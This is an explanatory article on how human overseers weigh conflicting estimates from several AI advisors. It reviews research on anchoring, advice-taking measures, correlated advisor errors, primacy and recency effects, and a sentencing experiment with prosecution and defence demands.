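# How human overseers combine conflicting estimates from several AI advisors

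## What anchoring means when the numbers come from advisors

An overseer of AI work is a person who receives estimates from AI systems and makes the final judgment. An advisor is any person or AI system that supplies such an estimate. In a hypothetical example, two AI reviewers examine the same program before its release. One estimates a 10% chance of a serious flaw and the other estimates 70%, but the overseer must enter a single figure on the release form. The overseer might average the two estimates to get 40%, adopt one reviewer's estimate, or keep their own guess of 30%.

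Two lines of psychological research bear on that choice. Anchoring research studies how seeing a number, the anchor, before making an estimate pulls the estimate towards that number by more than its information justifies. Advice-taking research studies how far people revise their own estimate after seeing someone else's. In both, the final figure moves towards the number shown. But anchoring researchers often choose numbers that deserve no weight, whereas a reviewer's 70% may rest on a real defect in the code. An overseer who refused to move towards it would then be wasting the review.

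### The standard experiment and its explanations

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes the standard anchoring experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then gave their own best estimate. Those who had seen 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%. The anchors were 55 points apart and the average estimates 20 points apart, so about 36% of the gap between two supposedly random numbers carried over into the estimates.

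*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 results from earlier studies and finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. It shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is random, when it belongs to a different dimension from the question, or when people only happen to see it beforehand. Effects are also smaller in studies that reward accuracy or try to counter the bias, although Mussweiler and colleagues had reported from older studies that neither prizes nor explicit warnings helped. The wheel of fortune is therefore a purer case of anchoring than most, and some of the effect in other experiments may come from people treating the anchor as a hint.

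The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, checks whether it is plausible, moves a step away if it is not, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Plausible values form a range around the truth, so the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. An overseer who finds anything from 20% to 50% plausible would come down from 70% and stop at 50%, or go up from 10% and stop at 20%. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that this account does not explain why plausible anchors also shift estimates, since a person has no reason to start adjusting from them.

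If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stop earlier and end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint of either twice or half the true length. Estimates after high and low hints differed by an average of 1,629 km for people under a two-minute limit and 1,507 km for people without one, and the difference between those gaps was well within chance. In another, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions, some with a seven-second limit. Anchoring was strong, and the limit made no difference to it. In the remaining two studies, people clicked on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing an answer. The usual anchoring effect disappeared in both,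 and on the visual scale people even overshot, giving lower estimates after high hints than after low ones. Because those two studies found no anchoring effect for time pressure to strengthen, the evidence against the prediction comes mainly from the first two. Across all four, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02.

The finding is evidence against the idea that people adjust steadily away from the anchor in one direction. Röseler and colleagues still prefer a version of adjustment in which people may also move back towards the anchor. The experiments also cannot fully rule out that people under a time limit make the same adjustments faster.

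Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. The comparison question leads a person to test whether the quantity might equal the anchor, which brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. An overseer who has just considered 70% would think of the untested module and the rushed deadline, while one who has considered 10% would think of the clean test run. The estimate would then rest on a lopsided selection of true facts. Two older findings suggested that anchoring depends on more than the number itself. Comparing the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a number affects later estimates of its height more than of its width, and anchoring effects can last a week. But the theory has done poorly in direct tests. Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified and cite, among others, work by Štěpán Bahník (2021), who found that anchors do not call up examples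 associated with their value.

According to the scale distortion theory, which Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012, an anchor changes the number a person gives but not the underlying belief. A middling number looks small after a large one on the same scale, so the person gives a larger number to express the same opinion. An overseer who thinks a flaw is "fairly unlikely" might enter 30% after seeing 70% but only 15% after seeing 10%. If this account is right, the overseer's view on a separate matter, such as whether the program needs another week of tests, should stay mostly the same. The distortion would still matter if someone else acted on the figure alone.

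People may also treat the anchor as information. Mussweiler and colleagues discuss an experiment in which estate agents valued a house using a ten-page booklet that gave a listing price of either $65,900 or $83,900. The agents' valuations followed the listing price, which does carry information about a house. Random anchors also influence estimates, though more weakly, so treating the anchor as information cannot fully explain anchoring. But it is a large part of what happens when the number comes from a competent advisor.

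### The three-step advice experiment

Advice-taking experiments measure how people use advice by having a person give an initial estimate, see an advisor's estimate of the same quantity, and then give a final estimate. Researchers call the person the judge and the arrangement the judge–advisor system. Participants have estimated quantities such as the opening year of the Suez Canal and the salaries of business-school graduates. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, researchers have more recently extended the method from human advisors to AI.

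Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, ran a typical advice-taking experiment. Fifty people estimated the number of coins in a glass in each of six photographs. They then saw the photographs again, with their own first estimates and a figure from an unnamed advisor, which the experimenters had set 20% above or below the true count. Participants then made a second estimate. Estimates within 10% of the true count could earn them a notebook.

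The usual measure of how much the advice counted is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the overseer in the invented example starts at 30%, sees only the estimate from the reviewer who said 70%, and enters 40%. The overseer has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the overseer ignores the advice and 1 if the overseer adopts it. Wang and Du's participants averaged 0.24. In two further experiments, participants gave advice more weight when the photographs were blurred (0.45) than when they were clear (0.36), and more weight when the advisor was trained (0.51) than when the advisor was untrained (0.20).

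Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. The mean weight was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), higher than in the first coin experiment. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 48% towards those who sounded good. Among the factors that could be tested together, only this description had a clear effect of its own on the overall weight. Too few studies recorded the advice's real accuracy to include it in that test. An AI reviewer's reputation may therefore matter a good deal to its influence, whether or not the reputation is deserved.

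With neutral advisors, the weight also depended on the type of question. It was 55% for subjective or uncertain quantities, such as stock forecasts, and 35% for quantities with a single correct answer. The chance of a flaw in an unreleased program looks more like a forecast than a coin count, so an overseer might well move further than the headline figure. These numbers may not apply well to the two reviewers, though. Bailey and colleagues found signs that published studies overstate the weight, and fewer than 6% of the studies in their pool examined the effect of several pieces of advice.

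An average of 0.39 also may not describe any individual. If six people out of ten ignored the advice and four adopted it fully, the average would be 0.4 even though nobody compromised. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice experiments, using a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common choice overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

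The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. This happened in 0.67% of cases in Wang and Du's first experiment and in 4.64% in their third. The ratio is also erratic when the advice is close to the initial estimate. An overseer who starts at 30%, receives advice of 32% and enters 36% has a weight of 3, although the estimate moved by only six percentage points. Researchers commonly change values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, as Wang and Du did for between 2.67% and 4.17% of their observations. This records a move away from the advice as if the overseer had ignored it, and Bailey and colleagues warn that it biases the average towards finding that people take advice.

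One proposed fix divides the size of the shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the overseer moved toward the advice or away from it. An overseer who starts at 30%, sees 70% and drops to 20% would score 10/(50 + 10), or about 0.17, as if the advice had been mildly persuasive. The original ratio gives −0.25, and the negative sign shows that the overseer moved away from the advice.

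With two advisors the ratio becomes hopeless. Let the overseer start at 40% and then see both 10% and 70%. An overseer who gives each reviewer a weight of 0.3 and the initial estimate the remaining 0.4 will enter 3 + 21 + 16 = 40%. The figure has not moved, although advice accounts for more than half of it. Regression handles this by fitting one equation to many judgments at once:

final estimate = w₁ × advice₁ + w₂ × advice₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × initial estimate + error

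Each w is the weight given to one advisor, and the remaining weight goes to the overseer's own estimate. A single judgment is not enough to determine both advisors' weights. An overseer who starts at 30%, sees 10% and 70%, and enters 42% may have used weights of 0.2 and 0.4, or may have ignored the first advisor and given the second a weight of 0.3. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a series of questions on which the advisors' numbers vary.

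Rebholz (2023) wrote out the regression for three advisors, applied it to data from an earlier experiment in which people saw three pieces of advice at once, and found no evidence that people weighted the three differently. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, report the same result and recommend regression weights instead of ratios. Regression has a limit that matters particularly for AI advisors. If two systems nearly always give similar numbers, the data contain little evidence of which one the overseer followed, and the separate weights become unreliable even when their sum is well determined. The choice of equation is also open to dispute. Kämmer (2023) reports a proposal by Dalal and Baines to replace the weight of advice with polynomial regression, which is more flexible and also allows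 curved relationships.

### When movement towards advice is a bias

Papers on AI advice sometimes treat any positive weight on the advice as a sign of anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's prediction shown. In a regression, the prediction carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate, which Rosbach and colleagues took as confirmation of anchoring bias. Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate overall, and nearly equal weights are about right when an advisor is independent and similarly skilled. In about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. Those errors could have consequences for patients, but sensible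 trust in a usually helpful advisor would also produce some of them.

In the same experiment, participants gave the AI prediction more weight under time pressure. Röseler and colleagues found no such increase with ordinary anchors. Both results make sense if hurried experts rely more on help because they have less time to make their own assessment. This is a reason to distinguish advice-taking from anchoring.

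Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, raises the objection against two 2022 experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. Participants used an AI model to help predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases consistent with that figure, but in the main part of the second experiment it was only about 60% accurate. Where the model was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who worked alone, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring. Collins replies that participants could have avoided doing worse only by ignoring the model, when everything they had been told and shown gave them reason to trust it. Where the model was right, the same participants did markedly better than the unaided group. Calling their behaviour biased requires a standard for what a person with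 that information should have done.

That argument is sound, so a weight of advice, high or low, cannot establish a bias by itself. An experiment can establish one if we know beforehand how much influence the advice should have. The wheel of fortune meets this condition because a random number should get a weight of zero. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) applied the idea to advisors. In four experiments, participants shifted their estimates towards advice that had been introduced to them as useless. The shift remained after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of the advice, and its anchoring component did not depend on how good the advice was. So an advisor's number can anchor in the strict sense, in addition to any information it provides. In the invented example, an overseer who learns that the second reviewer crashed and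 printed 70% as a default value should ignore that number, but these results suggest that many people would find that hard.

Another test keeps both numbers informative and varies only their order. A coin toss decides whether an overseer sees 10% or 70% first. Both groups of overseers have the same information, so their average final estimates should match. Higher estimates from the group that saw 70% first would indicate primacy, meaning the first number counted for more, while lower estimates would indicate recency, meaning the last number did. Experiments with two opposing anchors suit this comparison. The test works only if the order carries no information, since an overseer who knows that the most reliable system comes first has good reason to favour it. Equal averages would not prove that people weigh the numbers well, because both groups might overweight the 70% equally.

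Overseers may also anchor on their own initial estimate and not move far enough from it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this among the possible reasons why people give advice too little weight. Wang and Du object that people discount advice even when they receive it before they see the task, and so have no figure of their own. Anchoring may still be one of several causes, so a low weight of advice does not prove that an overseer is free of it.

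Readiness to take advice seems to be a more consistent personal trait than susceptibility to anchors. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, reanalysed three published experiments with 344 participants in total. People who took a lot of advice on some questions tended to do so on others, but their susceptibility to anchors showed no such consistency. Other differences between the experiments could not fully explain this contrast, and a matched comparison was still being planned.

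### What good combination looks like

Whether a weight of 0.39 on advice is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If the overseer and one advisor are equally accurate, neither leans systematically high or low, and their errors are independent, the best combination is the plain average, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Bailey and colleagues use this benchmark when they conclude that people take too little advice. With two such advisors, the overseer's own estimate should get one third of the weight and the advisors' estimates two thirds together. An overseer who began at 30% would then enter about 37% after seeing 10% and 70%.

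When sources differ in accuracy and their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over each source's error variance, which for an unbiased source is its average squared error. If the overseer is typically off by 20 points and an advisor by 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and the advisor should get a weight of 0.8. An overseer rarely knows these numbers for a new AI system, so equal weights are a reasonable starting point, although a good record of past performance should override them.

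Averaging helps most when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which is called bracketing. Suppose two advisors estimate the number of defects in a large program at 40 and 80, and the true number is 65. Their errors are 25 and 15, but the average of their estimates is 60, which misses by only 5 because one advisor's shortfall partly cancels the other's excess. If the true number is 90, both advisors are too low, so their errors of 50 and 10 don't cancel. The average is still 60, which misses by 30, the mean of the two errors. The overseer would have done better to follow the advisor who said 80. The error of the average is never larger than the advisors' mean error, but it can easily be larger than the best advisor's error. The overseer sees 40 and 80 in both cases, and so cannot tell from the size of the disagreement whether the truth lies between the estimates.

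Advisors who share data or methods tend to miss on the same side, as AI models often do, and bracketing then becomes rarer. Their mistakes are correlated errors. Let n advisors have no systematic lean, let each have an error variance of s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of their average:

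s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Four advisors with s = 20 each have an error variance of 400. With r = 0, their average has a variance of 400/4 = 100, so the typical error falls from 20 to 10. With r = 0.6, the variance is 400 × 2.8/4 = 280 and the typical error is still about 16.7, so the four advisors are only as accurate as about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more advisors of the same kind would help little, because the variance can never fall below rs², which is 240 here. Correlation also changes the weight an overseer should give their own estimate. Two equally good advisors who always make the same mistake count as one, so an overseer of similar accuracy with independent errors should keep half the weight, rather than the third that would be right if the two advisors were independent.

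Correlated errors also make advisors agree more closely. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) note in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* that advice from sources with dependent errors is usually less accurate but shows greater consensus. Under the assumptions above, the expected variance of the advisors' estimates around their own average is s²(1 − r). The four independent advisors would typically scatter by about 20 points and the four correlated ones by about 13, so an overseer who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the worse group more.

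## Whether the first or the second number counts for more

When the order of two conflicting numbers carries no information, it should not affect the final estimate. In experiments it often does, but in some the first number counts for more and in others the second does.

### Two anchors from the experimenter

Bixter and Luhmann (2025), in *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, extended the usual anchoring experiment from one anchor to two. In their first experiment, participants saw a low anchor, a high anchor, or both before making a numerical judgment. Those who saw both gave judgments between those of the other two groups, but the first anchor had a disproportionate influence. As a hypothetical example, suppose people estimate 25 after a low anchor alone and 45 after a high anchor alone. If both anchors had equal influence, people who saw both would estimate about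 35 in either order. If the first had more influence, they might estimate 32 when the low anchor came first and 38 when the high one did. The paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the first anchor's extra influence.

The second experiment found the same primacy effect with plausible and implausible anchors. An implausible anchor is a number that is very unlikely to be right, such as 102 °F for New York's average yearly temperature. People who treat anchors as hints should disregard such a number, so this result makes it harder to explain primacy as a belief that the first hint is better.

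In the third experiment, participants did a distracting task after each anchor, and the primacy effect was no longer statistically significant, though a smaller effect may have remained. The distraction may have cleared the first number from people's minds, so that the second got as much attention as the first had. It may also have weakened the influence of both anchors, which would shrink the difference between the two orders. Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether the anchors' total influence fell too.

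### Anchors that people produce themselves

In *Variations on anchoring*, Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) had participants produce their own anchors. Participants estimated the weight of a fox, then an elephant, then a donkey, with the first two estimates serving as low and high anchors for the third. Others estimated the elephant before the fox, and a control group estimated only the donkey. The analysis covered 388 people in Prague, who each answered 22 such questions on 22 different scales, including kilograms, kilometres per hour and degrees Celsius. Every person encountered each of 11 conditions twice. The researchers dropped one scale, monthly rainfall, because most people misjudged which comparison object was high and which was low.

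To compare answers given in different units, such as kilograms and degrees, the researchers ranked each answer against the control group's and converted the rank to a standard score, where 0 is a typical unanchored estimate. A single high anchor raised estimates by 0.150 and a single low one reduced them by 0.100. With both anchors, estimates were 0.117 above the control group's when the high anchor came second and 0.021 above when the low anchor came second. The second anchor therefore seemed to count for slightly more. The difference between the two orders was 0.098 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.206, p = .09).

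A gap of 0.098 is about the distance from the 50th to the 54th percentile of unanchored answers. Comparing it with the gap of 0.247 between the single-anchor conditions gives a rough estimate of the weights. If two anchors together have as much influence as one anchor alone, the second had about 70% of that influence and the first 30%. Across the confidence interval, the second anchor's share ranges from 48% to 92%. The data are therefore weak evidence of recency, since they are compatible with both an even split and the second anchor having nearly all the influence. Bahník and colleagues call for a replication.

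Another pair of results in the paper adds no separate evidence that the second anchor counts for more. Adding a second, opposite anchor clearly reduced the effect of the first (p = .001), while there was no clear sign that a first anchor reduced the effect of the second (p = .12). Both results come from the same four averages as the order comparison, and the difference between the two reductions is twice the 0.098 gap.

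The first anchor also influenced the second. People gave higher estimates for the low object when they had just estimated the high one, by 0.173 (p < .001). They also gave lower estimates for the high object after the low one, by 0.118, although that difference could be chance (p = .10). The second anchor was therefore less extreme than it would have been alone, and some of the first anchor's influence may have reached the final answer through it. This can't happen with AI reviewers, because a reviewer's 70% stays at 70% whatever the overseer read before. The lean towards the second number might be stronger when the numbers are fixed, but the experiment did not test this.

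Bahník and colleagues also tried to prevent anchoring by giving people reference points on the scale. Participants first estimated the weights of the fox and the elephant and imagined the two figures on a numerical scale. They then answered the anchor question about one of these animals and estimated the donkey's weight. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 0.044, which was not a significant difference (p = .54), and this gap was significantly smaller than the usual one (p = .01).

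The exercise may have worked simply because it introduced an opposite anchor, since its effect on the final estimate did not differ detectably from that of the two-anchor conditions. Bahník and colleagues think it more likely that the reference points steadied people's use of the scale. They note that the exercise left estimates of the anchor objects unchanged, whereas an opposite anchor shifted them. An overseer with two AI reviewers could do the equivalent by placing one program that rarely fails and one that often fails on the 0–100% scale before opening the reports. The exercise removed the effect of one self-generated anchor, but the experiment did not test it against two conflicting numbers or against numbers that deserve some weight.

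### What theories of anchoring predict for two numbers

If people estimate by insufficient adjustment, they can start from only one number at a time. Suppose overseers find anything from 20% to 50% plausible. A group that saw both 10% and 70% should then split into people who stop near 20% and people who stop near 50%. The group's average could fall in between even if hardly anyone's estimate did, and primacy would mean that most people start from the first number they see. Bahník and colleagues raise a difficulty for this account. Daniel Mochon and Shane Frederick reported in 2013 that two low anchors have a stronger effect than one, which is puzzling if people adjust from only one. The Prague data did not fully support that report, which weakens the objection. The time-pressure experiments by Röseler and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that people adjust steadily.

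Selective accessibility easily explains the in-between estimates, because each number brings to mind facts that fit it and the overseer then judges from both sets. But the theory does not settle which number should count for more. Facts that fit the first number might bias the search for facts that fit the second, which would give primacy, or the most recent facts might be the easiest to recall, which would give recency. A distracting task might let the first set fade before the second search begins, which would fit Bixter and Luhmann's third experiment. Another result in the Prague data fits the theory less well. Asking whether a donkey weighs more than an elephant should bring elephant-like facts to mind, but when people were not also asked to estimate the elephant's weight, the question had no detectable effect on their estimates of the donkey's weight (p = .16).

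If scale distortion explains anchoring, the last number should matter most, because each new number on the same scale should replace the previous one as the point of comparison. This fits the slight lean towards the second anchor in Prague but fits poorly with the primacy effect that Bixter and Luhmann found. In a stricter test, reported in *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared a target with an anchor, made several other comparisons on the same scale, and only then estimated the target. The later comparisons should have removed any distortion from the original anchor, but the estimates still shifted towards it.

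If people treat both numbers as information, they should average them regardless of order. This does not explain why the first number has more influence when the anchors are implausible. It also does not explain why people's own estimates of a fox and an elephant would shift their estimate of a donkey, since those estimates give them no new information.

### Answering once or after every item

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a more specific account of how order matters, the belief-adjustment model, in which a person holds a current estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives. They distinguished between people who revise after every item and people who respond once at the end.

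Someone who revises step by step moves part of the way towards each new number:

new estimate = current estimate + w × (new number − current estimate)

Suppose the overseer starts at 30% and always moves 39% of the way towards each new number, the average weight that Bailey and colleagues found for single pieces of advice. Seeing 10% lowers the estimate to about 22%, and then seeing 70% raises it to about 41%. In the opposite order, the estimate rises to about 46% and then falls to about 32%. The final estimates are nine points apart, and each leans towards the number that came last. The later number has a weight of 0.39, but the second step reduces the earlier number's weight to 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.24.

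An overseer who treats each report the same way when it arrives can therefore show a recency effect without forgetting anything or favouring the later reviewer. To weigh the initial estimate and both reviewers equally, the overseer would have to move halfway towards the first number but only a third of the way towards the second, which gives about 37% in either order.

In the model, an overseer who waits until the end to give an estimate starts from the first item and adjusts once for everything that follows. An overseer who starts at 10% and moves 40% of the way to 70% ends at 34%. One who starts at 70% and moves 40% of the way to 10% ends at 46%. The first number counts for more (primacy) when the adjustment is less than half the distance, and the second counts for more (recency) when it is more than half. The model predicts primacy here because it assumes that people give later items less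 weight when they take them together.

Hendrick and Costantini (1970), in *Number averaging behavior*, had already found that earlier numbers count for more when people average plain numbers. In their first experiment, 17 students listened to lists of six numbers, one every two seconds, and guessed the average within five seconds of the last. Each test list held three numbers between 100 and 200 and three between 5 and 50, with a true mean of 95.8. The students' mean guess was 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low numbers came first. Given the numbers in the lists, these guesses imply a weight of about 56% for the first three numbers and 44% for the last three. In a second experiment, the gap between high-first and low-first guesses was 14.0 for lists with a large difference between the high and low numbers and 8.2 for lists with a smaller one. An average weights every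 number equally, so the gap is a bias, although the students were told to give an impression and not to worry about accuracy.

Norman Anderson used a similar task in 1964 but asked for a guess after every number, and found strong recency. Hendrick and Costantini also cite experiments with lists of personality traits, in which primacy gave way to recency when people had to recall the words or say each one aloud. These tasks probably kept people's attention on the later items. The distracting task in Bixter and Luhmann's experiment could have had a similar effect by breaking up the sequence, but this is a guess.

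*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a direct test of the belief-adjustment model. When the evidence conflicted, people gave more weight to the later item, and this recency effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart. It persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task. Step-by-step revision predicts this increase with distance. At a constant w of 0.39, two numbers 60 points apart produce the nine-point gap above, and two numbers 20 points apart would produce a gap of about three. The order of the estimates may therefore affect an overseer more when two AI reviewers disagree sharply than when they nearly agree.

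The model matters for scientific evidence as well as numbers. In *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, Ernst, Hoekstra and colleagues (2018) expected people who read two conflicting studies to give more weight to the first. One of the team, the statistician Andrew Gelman, had suggested that researchers keep believing an exciting first result from a small study even after a larger study fails to confirm it. To test this, the team had 298 academics and 365 psychology students read about a treatment for panic attacks. A study of 40 people found that it worked (p = .02), and a study of 200 people found no evidence that it did (p = .34). Roughly half the participants read the small study first, and the rest read the large one first. After each study, everyone rated their belief in the treatment on a nine-point scale.

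Both the academics and the students gave more weight to the study they read last. Their final belief in the treatment was lower when the negative study came second. The difference was large, at about 1.07 standard deviations among the academics and 0.85 among the students.

Ernst and colleagues trace this mainly to the negative study, which reduced belief more when it came second, as a failed replication, than when it came first. They suggest that a run of failed replications in their field had made psychologists especially wary of results that don't replicate. The academics' ratings fit that explanation, since the positive study changed them by about the same amount whether it came first or second. The students' ratings fit it less well, because the positive study also changed them more when it came second. The evidence for this became strong once the researchers excluded 38 students whose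 ratings had moved in the wrong direction.

The belief-adjustment model offers another possible explanation. In this model, negative evidence reduces a belief in proportion to its current strength, so the reduction is larger after a positive study has strengthened the belief. Positive evidence likewise adds more after a negative study has weakened the belief, because the belief has more room to rise. The students showed both patterns, but the academics showed only the one for negative evidence.

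The order in this experiment may also have carried information. A large study's failure to confirm an earlier small one is evidence about how the small study's result arose, and a reader who knows that journals favour positive findings has some reason to distrust that result. The recency effect that Ernst and colleagues found is therefore not clearly a mistake. Two AI reviews in random order would make a cleaner test, because neither would be a check on the other.

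Averages can also hide large differences between people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants guess which of two states was true from four signals and report a probability after each. In one version, each signal was right 60% of the time, so three signals for one state and one against it justify a probability of about 69% in any order. Only a quarter to a third of the participants showed an order effect. They overreacted when the conflicting signal came last, reporting probabilities 25 to 57 percentage points lower, often low enough to favour the wrong state. The effect essentially disappeared once another signal followed the conflicting one. If overseers are similar, most would give nearly the same figure in either order, but a minority would move far towards the last report.

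Sarnoff's results also cast doubt on a basic assumption of step-by-step adjustment, that the current estimate sums up everything the person has seen. Participants reacted differently to the same signal depending on whether they had formed their current probability from earlier signals or been given it, so they seem to have considered the whole sequence. A meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter about intelligence analysis, likewise undermines key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. It finds that the amount of information, reliance on memory, accountability and the type of information probably all affect how much an item's position matters. The model is therefore a useful guide to some results, but the response format alone is not enough to predict an overseer's order effect.

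### Why the experiments may disagree

The timing of people's answers is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. Hendrick and Costantini's students answered at the end and showed primacy, while Anderson's participants answered throughout and showed recency. Ernst and colleagues and Sarnoff also asked for a response after each item and found recency. The fox and elephant estimates also came one after the other, but they were answers to different questions, not successive estimates of the donkey's weight, so the model applies to them only loosely.

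Another difference is that Bixter and Luhmann supplied both anchors, whereas people in Prague produced their own. People may remember a number better when they work it out than when they read it, and the first anchor can influence a second one they produce themselves. Neither experiment compared supplied and self-produced versions of the same numbers, so this explanation is a guess.

Bixter and Luhmann provide some direct evidence about delay, since their distracting task weakened primacy. Ernst and colleagues suspect that longer gaps have the opposite effect. Their participants read the studies one right after another, and primacy might appear if people had time to form a firm belief from the first result before seeing the contrary one. Both could be true, because doing a few minutes of unrelated work is very different from believing a result for several weeks. An overseer who receives the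 reviews on different days is closer to the longer gap, which Ernst and colleagues did not test.

The order effect does not seem to depend simply on whether the numbers are arbitrary or informative. In the number-averaging experiments, the numbers were exactly the information people needed, and the first ones still counted for more. Bixter and Luhmann also found primacy with plausible anchors, although a plausible number can still be arbitrary. Experiments that use anchors without reasons cannot show whether attaching a credible reason to each number would change the order effect.

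Order does not always matter. Imhoff and Nickolaus found no order effect when the two anchors were the prosecution's and the defence's sentencing demands, but the second speaker can have an advantage in debates between AI systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) raises the possibility of a recency effect in people who work with an AI system over many rounds, citing work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the latest outcome the most weight. That situation involves repeated evidence about one system rather than two systems' answers to one question.

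The best-supported expectation is that an overseer who enters a provisional figure after each of the two AI reviewers' reports will lean towards the second number, and that an overseer who reads both reports before entering anything will lean towards the first. Ernst and colleagues recommend checking for this with Gelman's time-reversal heuristic, in which the reader imagines having seen the results in the opposite order and judges them again. An overseer who settled on 41% after reading 10% and then 70% would ask what figure would have seemed right after 70% and then 10%. If the answer is 32%, the order has probably influenced the judgment, and a figure between 32% and 41% is easier to defend than either. The experiment did not test whether people can do this accurately, and someone who has already seen both numbers may find it hard to imagine not knowing the second.

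## Prosecution and defence demands in a sentencing experiment

Judges in criminal courts routinely hear two conflicting demands, a longer sentence from the prosecution and a shorter one from the defence, before deciding on a sentence. In Germany the prosecution speaks first, and some legal scholars have suspected that this disadvantages the defence because the first number influences the judge more. There was little evidence for this. Sentences at one Californian court closely followed the probation officer's suggestion, which was the first information the judge received, but the judge may have followed it because they trusted the probation officer. Most courtroom experiments had given participants only one demand, usually the prosecution's. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave participants both demands and varied the order.

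### Six versions of one case

The participants were 475 German law students, recruited in criminal law lectures. Each read a printed booklet about a man who paid his partner a surprise visit, found her kissing another man in a bar, and hit him over the head with a bottle. The victim died in hospital. The booklet contained police, medical and witness reports, the defendant's statement and criminal record, and both sides' closing arguments. Everyone in the case agreed that the crime was manslaughter, so the students only had to choose the length of the prison term. German law allows one to 15 years for this crime, so widely different demands could all be plausible.

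The prosecution demanded either 105 or 153 months, and the defence asked for either 75 or 27. The experiment used three of the four possible pairs, each in both orders. The table gives all figures in months.

| Condition | First demand | Second demand | Average of demands | Mean sentence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prosecution, 105 | Defence, 75 | 90 | 89.5 | 14.1 |
| B | Prosecution, 153 | Defence, 75 | 114 | 102.9 | 26.7 |
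| C | Prosecution, 153 | Defence, 27 | 90 | 84.7 | 30.9 |
| D | Defence, 75 | Prosecution, 105 | 90 | 87.9 | 21.1 |
| E | Defence, 75 | Prosecution, 153 | 114 | 102.6 | 26.3 |
| F | Defence, 27 | Prosecution, 153 | 90 | 85.8 | 28.4 |

Imhoff and Nickolaus preregistered three competing predictions. If sentences followed the first demand (primacy), they would be longest in B and C, which open with a demand for 153 months, and shortest in F. If they followed the last demand (recency), they would be longest in E and F and shortest in C. If they followed the average of the two demands, they would be longest in B and E and equal across the other four conditions.

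The third prediction was correct for all 15 pairs of conditions. Sentences in B and E were almost identical, and both were about 0.62 standard deviations longer than in each of the other four conditions, which did not differ detectably from one another. But seven of the 15 correct predictions were that two conditions would not differ, and with about 80 students per condition the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

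### How much each demand counted

When the defence asked for 75 months, raising the prosecution's demand from 105 to 153 months lengthened the mean sentence by 13.4 months if the prosecution spoke first (conditions A to B) and by 14.7 months if it spoke second (D to E). The average increase was about 14.1 months, or 0.293 months for each additional month the prosecution demanded. This matches the weight that Imhoff and Nickolaus obtained from a regression.

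For the defence, the relevant conditions are those in which the prosecution demanded 153 months. Sentences were 18.2 months longer when the defence asked for 75 months than when it asked for 27 if the prosecution spoke first (C to B), and 16.9 months longer if the defence spoke first (F to E). The average of 17.5 months, divided by 48, gives the regression weight of 0.365. Together with the means in the table, the two weights imply this equation:

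mean sentence ≈ 30.5 + 0.293 × prosecution's demand + 0.365 × defence's demand

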